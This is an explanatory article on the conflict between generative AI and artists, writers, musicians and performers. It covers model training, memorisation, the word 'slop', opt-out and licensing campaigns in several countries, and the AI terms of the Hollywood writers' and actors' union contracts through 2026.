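# Public opinion on AI and the opposition to it among artists, writers and designers

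## How generative AI came into conflict with creative work

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from large collections of existing work. Much of that work belongs to people who earn income from art, illustration, design, writing, music, photography or performance, and most of them never agreed to its use. Since image generators became publicly available in 2022, many of these creative workers have organised against the technology through open letters, strikes, lawsuits and boycotts, while others have used it as a tool. Over the same period, surveys have shown growing public doubt that AI will benefit society.

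Developers train generative AI on the work of people whose jobs it may replace. The power loom also threatened a skilled trade, but nobody needed weavers' cloth to build it. Artists, writers and designers therefore began complaining about losing jobs at the same time as they complained about having their work taken.

### How a model learns from scraped work

Building an image model begins with scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. A program follows links from page to page and records each picture with the text attached to it, often the short description that web designers add for blind readers. The London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with partners at LMU Munich and the firm Runway. The model was trained on more than two billion such pairs of pictures and text.

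Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, about a billion of them in this case, so that its output resembles the works it is shown. Most of the image generators of 2022 used a method known as diffusion, in which one round of training runs as follows:

1. The program takes a picture from the collection and covers it with random speckle, or "noise", sometimes lightly and sometimes until almost nothing of the picture remains.
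2. The model receives the speckled picture and its caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise.
3. The program compares that estimate with the noise it really added and computes the size of the error.
4. It shifts the internal numbers very slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

After billions of examples, the model's estimates of the noise are good enough that it can start from noise alone instead of a picture. The user types a description, and over a few dozen steps the model removes noise until an image that fits the words remains.

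Developers train language models on text in a similar way. A program splits books, news articles and forum posts into pieces, which are words or parts of words. The model gives a probability for each piece that might come next, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next piece more likely. To write, the software repeatedly picks a likely piece and adds it to the text. Chatbot developers add a further stage of training, using example answers and people's ratings to make the model's replies more helpful.

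Neither procedure checks who owns a page, so any rule about consent has to come from law, contract or a developer's own restraint.

### Imitated styles and accidental copies

Suppose an illustrator has posted three hundred paintings online over fifteen years, most of them captioned with the illustrator's name. The paintings share certain habits, such as cold light from the left, thin ink outlines and heavy fog. An image model in training learns to link the name to these habits because doing so reduces its error across the paintings, while memorizing the exact layout of one painting helps only with that painting. A user can then type the name with a subject the illustrator never painted and get a plausible picture in that style within seconds. Copyright generally protects particular works but not styles, a rule that developed when imitating a style took a person years of practice.

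An image model is too small to store copies of most of the works it was trained on. The first public Stable Diffusion model was a file of about four gigabytes, and it was trained on two billion pictures. That is roughly two bytes per picture, enough to store two letters of the alphabet.

That figure is an average, though, and models use more of their capacity on some works than on others. A famous painting, a film poster or a much-quoted song lyric may appear thousands of times in the training data, and adjusting the model's internal numbers to reproduce it exactly reduces the error each time it appears. Researchers call this memorisation. A prompt close to the original caption can produce a near-exact copy, as can a caption so unusual that it fits only one picture. Models can also reproduce fragments. Some early Stable Diffusion images carried a smeared version of the Getty Images watermark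 because the photo agency's mark appeared on so many of the training pictures. Developers can reduce memorisation, but not end it, by deleting duplicates before training and blocking outputs that match known works.

Sometimes users do the copying themselves, since many generators let anyone upload a photograph and ask for a variation. Michael Jones, who carves wooden animals with a chainsaw, has complained about AI-made images based on his sculptures, in which other people stand beside the carvings as if they had made them.

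Opponents who call image generators collage machines are therefore wrong about most outputs. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) reports that technology companies argue their systems study copyrighted material to learn to create new content, and that this is fair use, the United States doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Their account fits the typical case better, but it omits the minority of outputs that are memorised. It also overlooks that a developer has to copy a work to train on it, whatever the finished model retains.

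### How creative workers earn money

A commission is a fee for one new piece, such as a book cover, logo, product description or jingle. The risk is that clients will use generative AI instead of hiring someone. Small, hurried jobs look the most exposed, since the buyer often wants something adequate and cheap. These losses are hard to document because the client breaks no contract and illustrators cannot count inquiries they never received.

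Novelists, songwriters and stock photographers depend on royalties, which they earn each time someone buys, streams or reprints an existing work. No single client can cancel a back catalogue, so the threat is that machine-made work will crowd theirs out. Where a streaming service divides a fixed share of its revenue according to plays, every play of a machine-made track reduces what everyone else receives. People who live on royalties are also more likely to own rights that they could license, usually for payment.

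Animators, game artists, staff designers and journalists earn wages, and their employers decide how AI is used in their work. A studio may cut jobs, or keep them but have staff correct AI drafts. In the United States, employers normally own what staff produce on the job, so if a studio licensed its archive for AI training, the studio would be paid and its animators might get nothing. A novelist with twenty books in print has good reason to fight for licensing fees, but a salaried storyboard artist would probably benefit more from a contract clause on what the employer may automate.

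Many people draw on all three in the same year, and screen actors and screenwriters commonly receive pay for the job plus further payments when a production is reused. The harm they fear is generally called displacement, which means losing paid work because a client or employer uses AI instead, or being paid less because the client or employer could use AI.

### The main events, 2022 to 2026

- August 2022: Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, in the same year that Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 opened to the public.
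- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which put a capable language model in front of anyone with a web browser.
- December 2022: Artists filled the portfolio site ArtStation with images protesting against AI.
- May 2023: Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike with limits on AI among their demands, and the actors followed in July.
- November 2024: Coca-Cola ran three AI-made Christmas commercials, to immediate complaints from artists and ordinary viewers.
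- 4 November 2025: London's High Court gave judgment in Getty Images v Stability AI, a case in which, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted, many of the most interesting claims had fallen away at trial.
- 18 March 2026: The British government gave up its preference for letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner objects, according to Advanced Television's *UK begins AI copyright backdown* (2026).
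- 29 September 2026: A federal appeals court upheld a 2025 decision against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used notes from the legal database Westlaw to develop a competing search tool, in what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described as the first US appellate ruling on AI training and fair use.
- November 2026: Copyright owners filed eight new AI lawsuits in a single month, by the count of Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, a digest from the rights holders' group Copyright Alliance.

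Two of these events settled less than a headline might suggest. The British government dropped the opt-out as its "preferred" option, but Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* pointed out that some form of exception remained possible. In the Westlaw case, the appeal court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had built a direct competitor to the product it learned from, and its tool searched for court rulings rather than generating text or images.

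### The word "slop"

The conflict also produced an insult, "AI slop", for AI-made material that people see as low in effort and quality and produced in bulk. According to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), "slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s and food waste, as in pig slop, in the 1800s, before it came to mean rubbish in general. It was already applied to bad writing in 1897, when a book review complained of Americans "reading slop". A reader cited that review in *Ask LLOG*, a discussion of the word's origin on the linguists' blog Language Log. *Ask LLOG* also considered a possible source in "goyslop", an antisemitic coinage that Wiktionary traces to the message board 4chan in 2016, but settled on animal feed, which the 1897 review supports.

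The use of "slop" for AI output seems to have begun as a reaction to the image generators of 2022, among commenters on 4chan, YouTube and the programmers' forum Hacker News, according to *First came ‘spam’. Now, with AI, we’ve got ‘slop’* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. The term had reached print by January 2024, when a Rolling Stone article used the phrase "AI-generated slop", an example collected by O'Toole (2024) in *Word*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. The programmer Simon Willison took it up that May in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024), which compared slop to spam and defined it narrowly as material generated mindlessly and pushed on people who never asked for it. Many people have since applied the word to any AI-made picture, good or bad.

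Google helped spread the word "slop" that same month by placing AI-written answers at the top of its American search results. One answer suggested adding glue to pizza to hold the cheese on. In June, The Star still treated it as uncertain whether the word would last. Willison's *Voting opens for Oxford Word of the Year 2024* records that Oxford shortlisted "slop" but chose "brain rot".

Merriam-Webster, The Economist and the American Dialect Society all chose "slop" as their word of the year for 2025. Merriam-Webster announced its choice in mid-December, and its president, Greg Barlow, called it "almost a defiant word when it comes to AI" in an interview quoted in Deseret News' *Merriam-Webster’s Word of the Year for 2025 is a short, blunt one* (2025). The American Dialect Society followed on 9 January 2026, with a vote at a meeting of more than three hundred participants. In the society's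 announcement, *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, Zimmer (2026) observed that "AI slop" had been a nominee a year earlier and that "slop" no longer needed "AI" in front of it. By December 2026 the term had spread from pictures to politics, and Oxford University Press' *Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026) went to "slopaganda", low-quality propaganda made with generative AI.

Lexicographers and linguists can establish that a word has caught on, but their choices are weak evidence of what the public thinks of AI. Merriam-Webster itself remarked of the year's slop that "people found it annoying, and people ate it up." Not everyone agrees that AI output deserves such a negative label. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* places it in a centuries-old pattern in which a new medium brings a flood of rubbish, audiences adapt, and some of the excess turns into art.

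### Five positions and three questions

Creative workers and their allies have responded in roughly five ways. Some would accept AI training on published work if developers asked first and paid for a licence. They object to opt-out systems, which allow use until the owner objects. Others care most about control at work and want contracts that limit what employers may do with AI, whoever owns the training data. Some go further and refuse to use generative AI, and often won't work with or buy from those who do. Critics of AI hype challenge the companies' promises, which they believe go well beyond the evidence. Adopters use the software in their own creative work and defend doing so.

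Many people hold more than one of these views. Willison is "a big proponent" of language models as personal tools, but he refuses to publish slop because he considers it rude to share unreviewed machine output. A novelist could, without contradiction, sue over AI training, support a strike and let a chatbot draft publicity copy.

Such combinations are possible because the argument mixes three separate questions: what AI can do, whether it does good, and who gains. When a publisher replaces a commissioned book cover with a generated one, the first question is whether the software can make a cover that sells the book, and the second is whether readers are better off. Whatever the answers, the publisher gains the fee it would have paid the illustrator.

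Evidence about one objection to generative AI often has no bearing on the others. When Google's search answers appeared, Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University objected that they encourage people to accept instead of think, a criticism that would apply even if every answer were correct. Jokes about six-fingered hands in AI images are claims about capability, and they become outdated as the models improve. The same improvement makes illustrators' complaints about pay more pressing, because better image generators can more easily replace their work.

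The critics of hype and the people who fear displacement are somewhat at odds, since a tool that does poor work shouldn't be able to take anyone's job. The writer Cory Doctorow suggested a way to reconcile the two views in a May 2024 post that O'Toole preserved. He argued that bosses who pay for AI are not thinking about whether it will ever make good art; they believe they have enough market power to sell whatever it produces. If that is right, poor quality protects creative workers only where customers can buy elsewhere. Poll results are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because a person who doubts that AI will benefit society may doubt the software, its effects or how the proceeds will be divided.

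## The case for consent, credit and payment

Creative workers who want consent and payment argue that nobody can build AI models without existing works, that the people who made those works never agreed, and that the models compete with them for the same clients. Each of these things is common on its own. Young novelists learn from older ones without asking, and later compete with them for readers. Creative workers object to a company copying billions of works to build a commercial product, paying for everything else the product needs, and selling it to the customers of the people whose work it copied.

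The composer Ed Newton-Rex, who has organised much of the opposition, argued in remarks reprinted by The Art Newspaper that AI companies need people, computing power and data, but expect to get the data for free. He said they spend as much as $1 million on an engineer and $1 billion on a model. The British government is keen to attract AI investment, but its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concedes that models "would not be able to learn without human creativity" and that their outputs may compete with the creators the models learn from.

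A weakness of this argument is that developers need a vast number of works but rarely any particular one. If a single illustrator refuses, the model will be no worse. The need for training data is therefore a better argument for paying creative workers as a group than for paying any one of them a high price.

Some campaigners value consent for reasons other than money. In *Australia's creators are not a tech subsidy*, an open letter from the Australian recording industry association ARIA, the signatories ask for "the right to say yes or no" and warn that AI systems could irreversibly absorb First Nations songs, stories and images. A licence fee would not resolve the objection of a community that does not want its songs in a model at all.

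### What campaigners ask for

The usual demands are payment, disclosure of the training data, and prior consent, which means that a developer may use a work only if its owner has agreed first. Disclosure attracts the least attention, but consent and payment depend on it. A translator who doesn't know whether a developer used her books can't ask for a fee or sue.

A British petition, Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty to disclose works in enough detail for creators to find their own. It drew more than 10,000 signatures, but Parliament requires 100,000 before it considers a debate. The government replied in August 2026, promising to look at best practice. Technology companies had told ministers that they supported transparency if commitments stayed general and industry took the lead. Transparency on those terms would probably not help a translator find their own work.

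Credit is harder to define. A magazine can print an illustrator's name beside a picture, but an image generator draws on so many pictures that a list of names would mean little. Most campaigns instead ask developers to disclose the whole training collection, and a few ask for limits on imitating named artists.

### Why campaigners reject opt-out

AI companies and some governments have offered opt-out rules as a compromise. Newton-Rex's opposition is hard for them to dismiss because he has run such schemes himself. He co-founded the AI music company Jukedeck in 2014, worked for TikTok's owner ByteDance after it bought Jukedeck, and then led Stability AI's audio division. He resigned in 2023 over the company's claim that fair use covered its training. In 2024 he said that "even the most well-run opt-out schemes get missed by most people" who could use them.

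Newton-Rex (2024), *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, begins with the practical difficulty of opting out. The most common method is a small text file called robots.txt, in which a website's owner lists the crawlers that should stay off the site. It covers only sites the owner controls, so a photographer can block crawlers from her portfolio but not from a client's site that uses the same photograph in an advertisement. Labels attached to a work's own file can follow it to other sites, but X removes them when people upload images, and plain text can't carry them. A central register of objections, with software to spot the registered works, would still miss lyrics in a recording or an article in a screenshot.

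Objections also come too late for models that already exist. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and opened it to all developers in July 2023, so an author's objection in between would not have stopped the release. According to Newton-Rex, no opt-out scheme had ever made a developer retrain a model from scratch, and nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

Few people use the opt-outs they have. When the music library AudioSparx let its members withdraw from a training deal with Stability AI, 10 percent did. Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic, found in July 2024 that 16 percent of the hundred most visited sites on its network blocked AI crawlers, as did about 3 percent of the top million. Newton-Rex compares these figures with a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, in which 95 percent wanted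 developers to ask permission. He concludes that most people don't realise they can object.

These numbers are weaker evidence than he suggests. Some AudioSparx members may have stayed in because they liked the deal. Many of the million websites presumably belong to shops, banks and other businesses with no songs or novels to protect. His example of Udemy, an online teaching platform, is more relevant, because many of its teachers didn't hear about the chance to opt out until after it had closed.

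Biga (2026) defends opt-out as the balanced choice in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for. Biga argues that opt-out spares developers from negotiating a licence for every item, while owners can still withhold their work and copyright still applies to whatever the model produces. Biga grants that the system needs a standard, machine-readable way to object, and that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners. Applying copyright to outputs also protects owners less than this argument suggests, because copyright generally doesn't cover style.

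In a shorter article, *Generative AI opt-outs are unfair and unworkable*, Newton-Rex accepts that opt-outs can make sense for pension contributions or marketing emails, where staying in does no harm or people get a clear chance to leave. But a composer gets no clear chance to opt out when a crawler finds their music in a stranger's video.

Campaigners have not always opposed an opt-out. The Australian media union MEAA asked for the power to opt out in July 2024 (Global Voices, 2026), two years before much of the country's creative sector united against an opt-out.

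### What the campaigns have won

Campaigners have been better at stopping new copyright exceptions than at getting new duties imposed on AI companies. Their best-known text is the Statement on AI Training, a 29-word sentence that Newton-Rex published on 22 October 2024. The signatories call unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works" and want it prohibited. Fortune's *AI sparks backlash from ABBA, Radiohead, and The Cure* (2024) named the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, the actor Julianne Moore and ABBA's Björn Ulvaeus among them. About 20,000 people signed within days, and the total later approached 50,000, according to Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer*. The statement was not addressed to any particular government or company, and it mainly brought publicity.

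The British campaign opposed a copyright exception with an opt-out, the government's preferred option in a consultation that opened on 17 December 2024. On the closing day, 25 February 2025, more than a thousand musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released *Is This What We Want?*, a silent album that Newton-Rex had organised. It consists of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces, and its twelve track titles form a sentence saying that the government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies.

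The consultation drew 11,520 responses. About 88 percent of respondents backed licences in all cases and 3 percent backed the government's plan, according to a report in The Bookseller that Currier quotes. Many respondents had adapted template letters, so the percentages are a better measure of who mobilised than of what the country thought. Sources close to the technology secretary had signalled the government's March 2026 retreat as early as May 2025, according to Computer Weekly. Musicians and authors had criticised the plan, and so had some in the AI sector, who thought it stricter than the rules in other countries.

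British creators have gained little beyond that retreat. In early 2026 five organisations representing illustrators, authors, musicians, photographers and performers published a report drawing on evidence from more than 10,000 creators. According to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, they asked the government for consent, licensing, ethical training data, accountability and proper pay. In its own report that March, the government proposed no disclosure law and declined to intervene in licensing. Seven months later Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, was still asking which minister was responsible for the subject, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026).

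Australian campaigners won a clearer victory, but then had to defend it. MEAA's "Stop AI Theft" campaign included an open letter to the heads of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X, demanding payment for past and future use of creative work. In October 2025 the government ruled out a text and data mining exception, which the Attorney-General's Department said would have let developers train on Australian work without permission or payment. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, went further in a speech in July 2026, saying, "Not everything produced in Australia is up for grabs" (Manfredi, 2026, *Australia vs. AI*).

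Two months later, a senator tabled confidential government proposals that would allow AI training by default on work that its owners had not "digitally protected". *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (Information Age, 2026) links the proposals to the government's wish for American investment. An OpenAI executive had reportedly said the company wasn't ready to discuss training models in Australia while copyright was an obstacle. Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, replied, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

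More than 4,000 people and organisations have signed the ARIA letter, including songwriters, authors, journalists, photographers and music publishers. They call on the government to get AI companies to negotiate local licences, and they reject any fund that a technology company could shut down. The government was still considering its proposals in late November 2026, when APRA started another campaign, "Not theirs to take", according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026).

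In the United States, the Human Artistry Campaign launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation" in January 2026 with more than 700 signatories, including Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett, R.E.M. and two photographers' associations. They accused technology companies of "theft on a grand scale" and of trying to change the law so they could continue it. The campaign bought full-page newspaper advertisements but has won no obvious concession. Its position was milder than its slogan. PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* describes it as treating both licensing and opt-out mechanisms as practical steps.

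Two European campaigns are too recent to judge. In one, Dutch organisations of authors and journalists protested at Meta's Amsterdam office on 29 September 2026 under the name Opstand.ai, demanding transparency, control and fair compensation. They called the protest the start of a longer campaign. The organisations told van der Ceelen (2026, *Opstand.ai*) that Meta had trained on books from illegal online libraries and so could not rely on the European exception. They expect a court to settle whether it can.

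On 8 October the Hungarian collecting society Artisjus and a performers' rights association published a manifesto aimed at lawmakers, which anyone may sign. The songwriter János Bródy and the singer Mariann Falusi were among the first to sign. PCWPlus' *AI manifesztót tett közzé az Artisjus* lists the manifesto's four demands: music generators should need permission to train and permission to imitate a named artist, authors and performers should share in the income from AI music, and listeners should be able to tell a human recording from an imitation.

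### Labels, publishers and freelancers

Record labels and publishers have signed the same letters as freelancers. Publishers Weekly's *Publishers Sign Petition Condemning Theft by AI Companies* (2024) reported that the Association of American Publishers backed the 29-word statement. Penguin Random House, the largest English-language trade publisher, announced its support in *PRH Joins Worldwide Coalition Condemning Unlicensed Use of Creative Works* (2024). The signatories all want unlicensed training to stop, but they disagree about what should replace it.

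Companies with large catalogues mostly want a good price. Warner, Universal and Sony have made deals with AI platforms, and IT Brief Australia lists similar deals by News Corp, The Guardian and Getty Images. Universal's Jonathan Dworkin compares the strategy to the music industry's defeat of piracy, which he thinks happened because streaming was a better product. That may be good business for Universal, but a licensed music generator can take work from a session guitarist just as easily as an unlicensed one, and the licensing fee may go only to the label.

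In 2024, HarperCollins gave many of its nonfiction authors the choice of a one-time AI licence, according to Writer Beware's *Turning Copyright on Its Head* (2025). Writer Beware also notes that more book contracts now include clauses about AI. Some protect authors from publishers' use of AI for editing and production, while others protect publishers from authors who use AI without disclosing it.

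### Who would receive the money

Some critics of copyright think new rights would not help creators, because companies have much more bargaining power. Cory Doctorow, who advises the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compares such rights to extra lunch money for a bullied child, which the bully will take. If a legislature gave every author control over AI training on their work, publishers would include that right in their standard contracts, and a first-time novelist with only one offer would sign it away to get the book deal. The publisher could then license its whole list to an AI company, and the novelist would get whatever share the contract provided.

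The foundation's article, published by Techdirt as *AI And Copyright* (2025), cites the early years of streaming, when Google reportedly paid a single music label more than $400 million. The Authors Alliance, an American nonprofit for writers who want their work widely read, has also resisted new restrictions and argues that training is generally fair use.

Doctorow's objection is strong where creators depend on a few large buyers, but it applies less to illustrators and self-published authors who keep their own rights. The same reasoning may also count against existing copyright, since authors routinely sign over parts of that too, yet few conclude that they would be better off without it.

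A second objection is that the sums would be tiny. Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won't Make Anything "Fair"* argues that training uses so many works that no creator would benefit significantly, and that the money would go to collecting societies or corporate intermediaries. Little is publicly known about the terms of real licences, so the example below uses invented fees. It assumes that one payment covers the training of one model, every work earns an equal share whatever its length or popularity, a collecting society keeps 15 percent for its costs, and an agency or publisher takes half of the rest.

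| | Pictures from the open web | Published books |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed fee | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Assumed number of works | 2 billion | 200,000 |
| Share per work | $0.50 | $500 |
| After the society's 15 percent | $0.425 | $425 |
| After the agency's or publisher's half | $0.2125 | $212.50 |
| What one creator receives | $63.75 for 300 paintings | $4,250 for 20 novels |

The picture fee is deliberately generous, equal to the most that Newton-Rex thinks a company spends on a whole model. The number of pictures is roughly what Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion. The illustrator still gets only about $64, or $127.50 without an agency. To raise that $64 to $6,375, the developer would have to pay $100 billion. The sceptics are therefore right about pictures scraped from the web, at least if the money is shared equally. Their case is weaker for books, where the money is divided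 among fewer works and the novelist's payment would be worth having, though not enough to live on.

### The case for collective licensing

Supporters of collective licensing want collecting societies to bargain with AI companies for their members. A society gathers its members' rights, sells an AI company one licence for all of them, and divides the proceeds by fixed rules. Noor van der Heijden of the Dutch authors' association told van der Ceelen that writers, journalists and translators find it hard to reach agreements with large technology companies on their own.

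Pooling can also meet Doctorow's objection if the rules guarantee the creator a share that no contract can remove. Music offers a partial precedent, since performing-rights societies commonly pay songwriters directly rather than sending all the money through publishers. When musicians and authors lobbied the Australian parliament in July 2026, ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, cited the existing system for online music as the model for AI, according to ArtistDirect's *Australian Creatives Rally at Parliament House to Push AI Licensing Reforms* (2026).

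Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era* argues, against legal scholars who find such schemes too cumbersome, that workable payment systems have followed earlier technologies. It adds that AI companies are profiting at creators' expense, and that the law of unjust enrichment may require them to compensate creators even where copyright law does not. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a separate legal right over AI training. But that right would belong to copyright holders, so Doctorow's objection would apply wherever a publisher or label holds the copyright.

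The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, warns that a collective licensing scheme might cover major publishers and large image libraries but miss independent creators whom no society represents. "Extended" collective licensing covers them too by letting a society license the work of non-members, usually unless they object. One of the leaked Australian proposals worked much like this.

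The Australian proposals alarmed large rights holders. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and its co-signatories told Albanese in October that the proposals would let developers take work without permission, push down its price and destroy the market for voluntary licences. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) warned in November that creators would receive a minuscule fraction of their work's value. Both groups speak partly for companies that can negotiate good deals alone. A freelance illustrator has less to lose if the voluntary market ends, because it was never likely to include her. But organisations of individual creators also dislike letting developers use work by default. In *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026), all 23 members of the British Creators' Rights Alliance urged Australia not to adopt an opt-out.

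If a collecting society waits for each small creator to join, many will never be paid. Including them automatically lets the society pay them, but without asking for their consent first.

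## The case for control at work

Even if a film studio paid the copyright owners for every picture used to train an image model, its animators would object if it then used the model to replace half of them. Entertainment unions therefore want a say in when employers use generative AI, whose likeness or script they use, and who keeps the savings.

Copyright gives union members little help, because a Hollywood studio normally owns both the scripts it commissions and the footage it shoots. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen actors and broadcasters, describes its consent rules in its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* as exceptions to the employer's rights under copyright law. It compares them to residuals, the payments actors receive when a production is reused. Actors won residuals by bargaining, which they could do because they were able to stop production.

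The union did not try to ban AI. It told members that federal labour law limits what it can make employers negotiate, and that a ban would not bind companies outside its contracts.

### The writers' strike

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, began a 148-day strike on 2 May 2023. AI was one of its demands, alongside pay and streaming residuals. August (2023), a screenwriter on the guild's negotiating committee, writes in the post *My history with AI* that the guild wanted to stop AI from writing or rewriting members' scripts and to keep the scripts themselves out of AI systems.

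The guild made more progress on the first. Screenwriters earn less for a rewrite than for an original script, which gave studios a reason to generate a bad draft with AI and hire someone to fix it. If an original script cost $100,000 and a rewrite $35,000 (both invented figures), the AI draft would save the studio $65,000, even if the writer had to replace every line.

Under the 2023 Writers Guild contract, a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated draft to rewrite must pay them as the first writer, so it saves no money on the writer's fee. AI text does not count as "source material", the term for an existing work on which a script is based, so it can't reduce a writer's credit or "separated rights". The Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* describes separated rights as the right to exploit the work in other formats, such as books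 and plays. Companies must also tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, including notes. They can't make a writer use AI, though a writer may choose to if the company agrees.

These rules protect writers who get hired, but they don't require studios to hire writers. According to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for members, the rule on AI drafts applies to text that has not been "previously published or exploited". The rule might therefore not cover a studio that bought the rights to an AI-written novel.

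The guild won very little on its second aim. Fortune (2023) reported that studios remained free to train AI on scripts they owned. The guild kept only the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law.

### The actors' strike and digital replicas

SAG-AFTRA's film and television members struck for 118 days, from 14 July to 9 November 2023. Their main AI concern was the digital replica, a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness. The union said studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and reuse their images indefinitely, but the studios denied this.

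The resulting contract requires a producer to give 48 hours' notice of a scan, or notice at hiring if the job starts sooner. The actor must sign a separate consent, and the producer must provide a "reasonably specific description" of how it will use the replica. A new project or a different use generally needs new consent and usually further payment. A producer can't use the replica to avoid hiring an actor it would otherwise have hired for a week.

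But a producer can make the scan a condition of the job. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) confirms that an actor who refuses might not be hired. A star can probably refuse and keep the part, while a background actor offered one day's work probably can't. Cory Doctorow similarly objects to new copyrights because people with little bargaining power will sign them away. But the union contract does set some terms that a producer can't negotiate down.

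The contract also left producers considerable freedom. They could alter a performance digitally without new consent if the changes stayed within the original script, performance or recording, and they could use a replica to dub the performance into another language. The contract did not require consent for AI training. For characters that AI generated from scratch, producers only had to notify the union and bargain with it.

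### The video-game strike

Video-game performers work under a separate SAG-AFTRA agreement. They went on strike on 26 July 2024 and suspended the strike on 11 June 2025. The two sides had already settled most other issues but still disagreed about AI.

The union and the companies disagreed over which performers would be protected. A game character may combine one person's voice with another's movements, recorded by sensors on the body. The union argued that the companies' offer would let the companies treat some movement performers' work only as data. It wanted consent and payment for everyone whose performance could be replicated.

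In July 2025, members ratified a contract that requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, which stops companies from generating new lines in their voices.

*Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, lists noise reduction, pitch adjustment and character rigging (building the digital skeleton that makes a figure move) among the standard techniques that need no consent or extra pay. These exclusions are understandable because developers had used such tools for years. Problems will arise when software sold for cleaning up a recording can also change the performance.

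### What the 2026 contracts added

Neither union went on strike in 2026. The writers reached a deal after about three weeks of talks (Fortune, 2026) and kept their 2023 protections. The only new AI term in the deal concerns the sale of scripts for training.

The contract text published by the WGA (2026) requires a company to notify the guild when it licenses scripts for AI training and, if asked, to meet and discuss the deal, "including remuneration, if any". It does not require the company to pay writers. The duty applies only if an unaffiliated buyer pays the company and uses the scripts to train a commercial system open to the public. A studio that trained its own private model on its archive would not have to tell the guild under this clause.

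Some licences for other uses may fall outside it too. Disney's agreement with OpenAI, announced in December 2025, was to let the video generator Sora use more than 200 Disney characters. According to Laughing Place's *Disney and OpenAI*, the guild objected and planned to ask Disney how user-made videos would draw on writers' material. A licence to generate videos of a character does not clearly include permission to train on a script.

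The writers had put much of their effort into their health fund. In its summary of the deal, the WGA projects $280 million in new company contributions over the contract. In return, writers will begin paying premiums for their own cover, and most minimum rates will rise by only 1.5 percent in the first year. Both unions also agreed to four-year contracts instead of the usual three. The extra year may work against them, since the AI terms now run until 2030 and the technology changes within months.

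SAG-AFTRA won more on AI. Its members approved their contract in June with 91.42 percent of returned ballots, up from about 78 percent in 2023, when some opponents objected to the AI terms. The description of the main changes below draws on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) and the union's earlier answers to members.

| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
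|---|---|---|
| Replica made from existing footage, with no scan | Coverage not explicit | Same protection as a scanned replica |
| Replica the producer did not create | Consent required, pay negotiable | At least the day rate, plus residuals where an actor would earn them |
| Dubbing into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Use during a strike | Allowed within consent already given | Barred where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
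| Reason for a scan | None required | Business reason required, but the producer need not volunteer it |
| Selling performances for AI training | No duty to notify | Notice and a meeting, with no guaranteed payment |

The actors accepted annual pay rises of 3 percent, after a first-year rise of 7 percent in 2023. In October 2026, SAG-AFTRA members also ratified four-year television animation contracts. *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) described the contracts as expanding members' AI protections.

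### Tilly Norwood and synthetic performers

The hardest bargaining was over "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like human actors but do not copy any identifiable person. The best known is Tilly Norwood, which the London studio Particle6 launched in autumn 2025. In July 2026 the studio announced that the character would star in a feature film, *Misaligned*, which had not been released by the end of September.

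SAG-AFTRA rejects the term "actor" for the AI character Tilly Norwood. *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy* (Pierrepont, 2026) reports the union's view that Norwood is the product of software trained on performers' work without permission or payment. Eline van der Velden, the founder of Particle6, presents Norwood's debut film as proof that AI belongs in high-quality filmmaking and isn't just a cheap substitute for people. Van der Velden also told CBS News that Norwood creates work for Hollywood's creative workers. That may be true of the people who make the film, but it doesn't address the objection of an actor who might have played the part.

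SAG-AFTRA was expected to propose a charge known as the "Tilly Tax". A producer using a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what an actor would have earned, which would have removed much of the saving. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, studio sources said this was unacceptable because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

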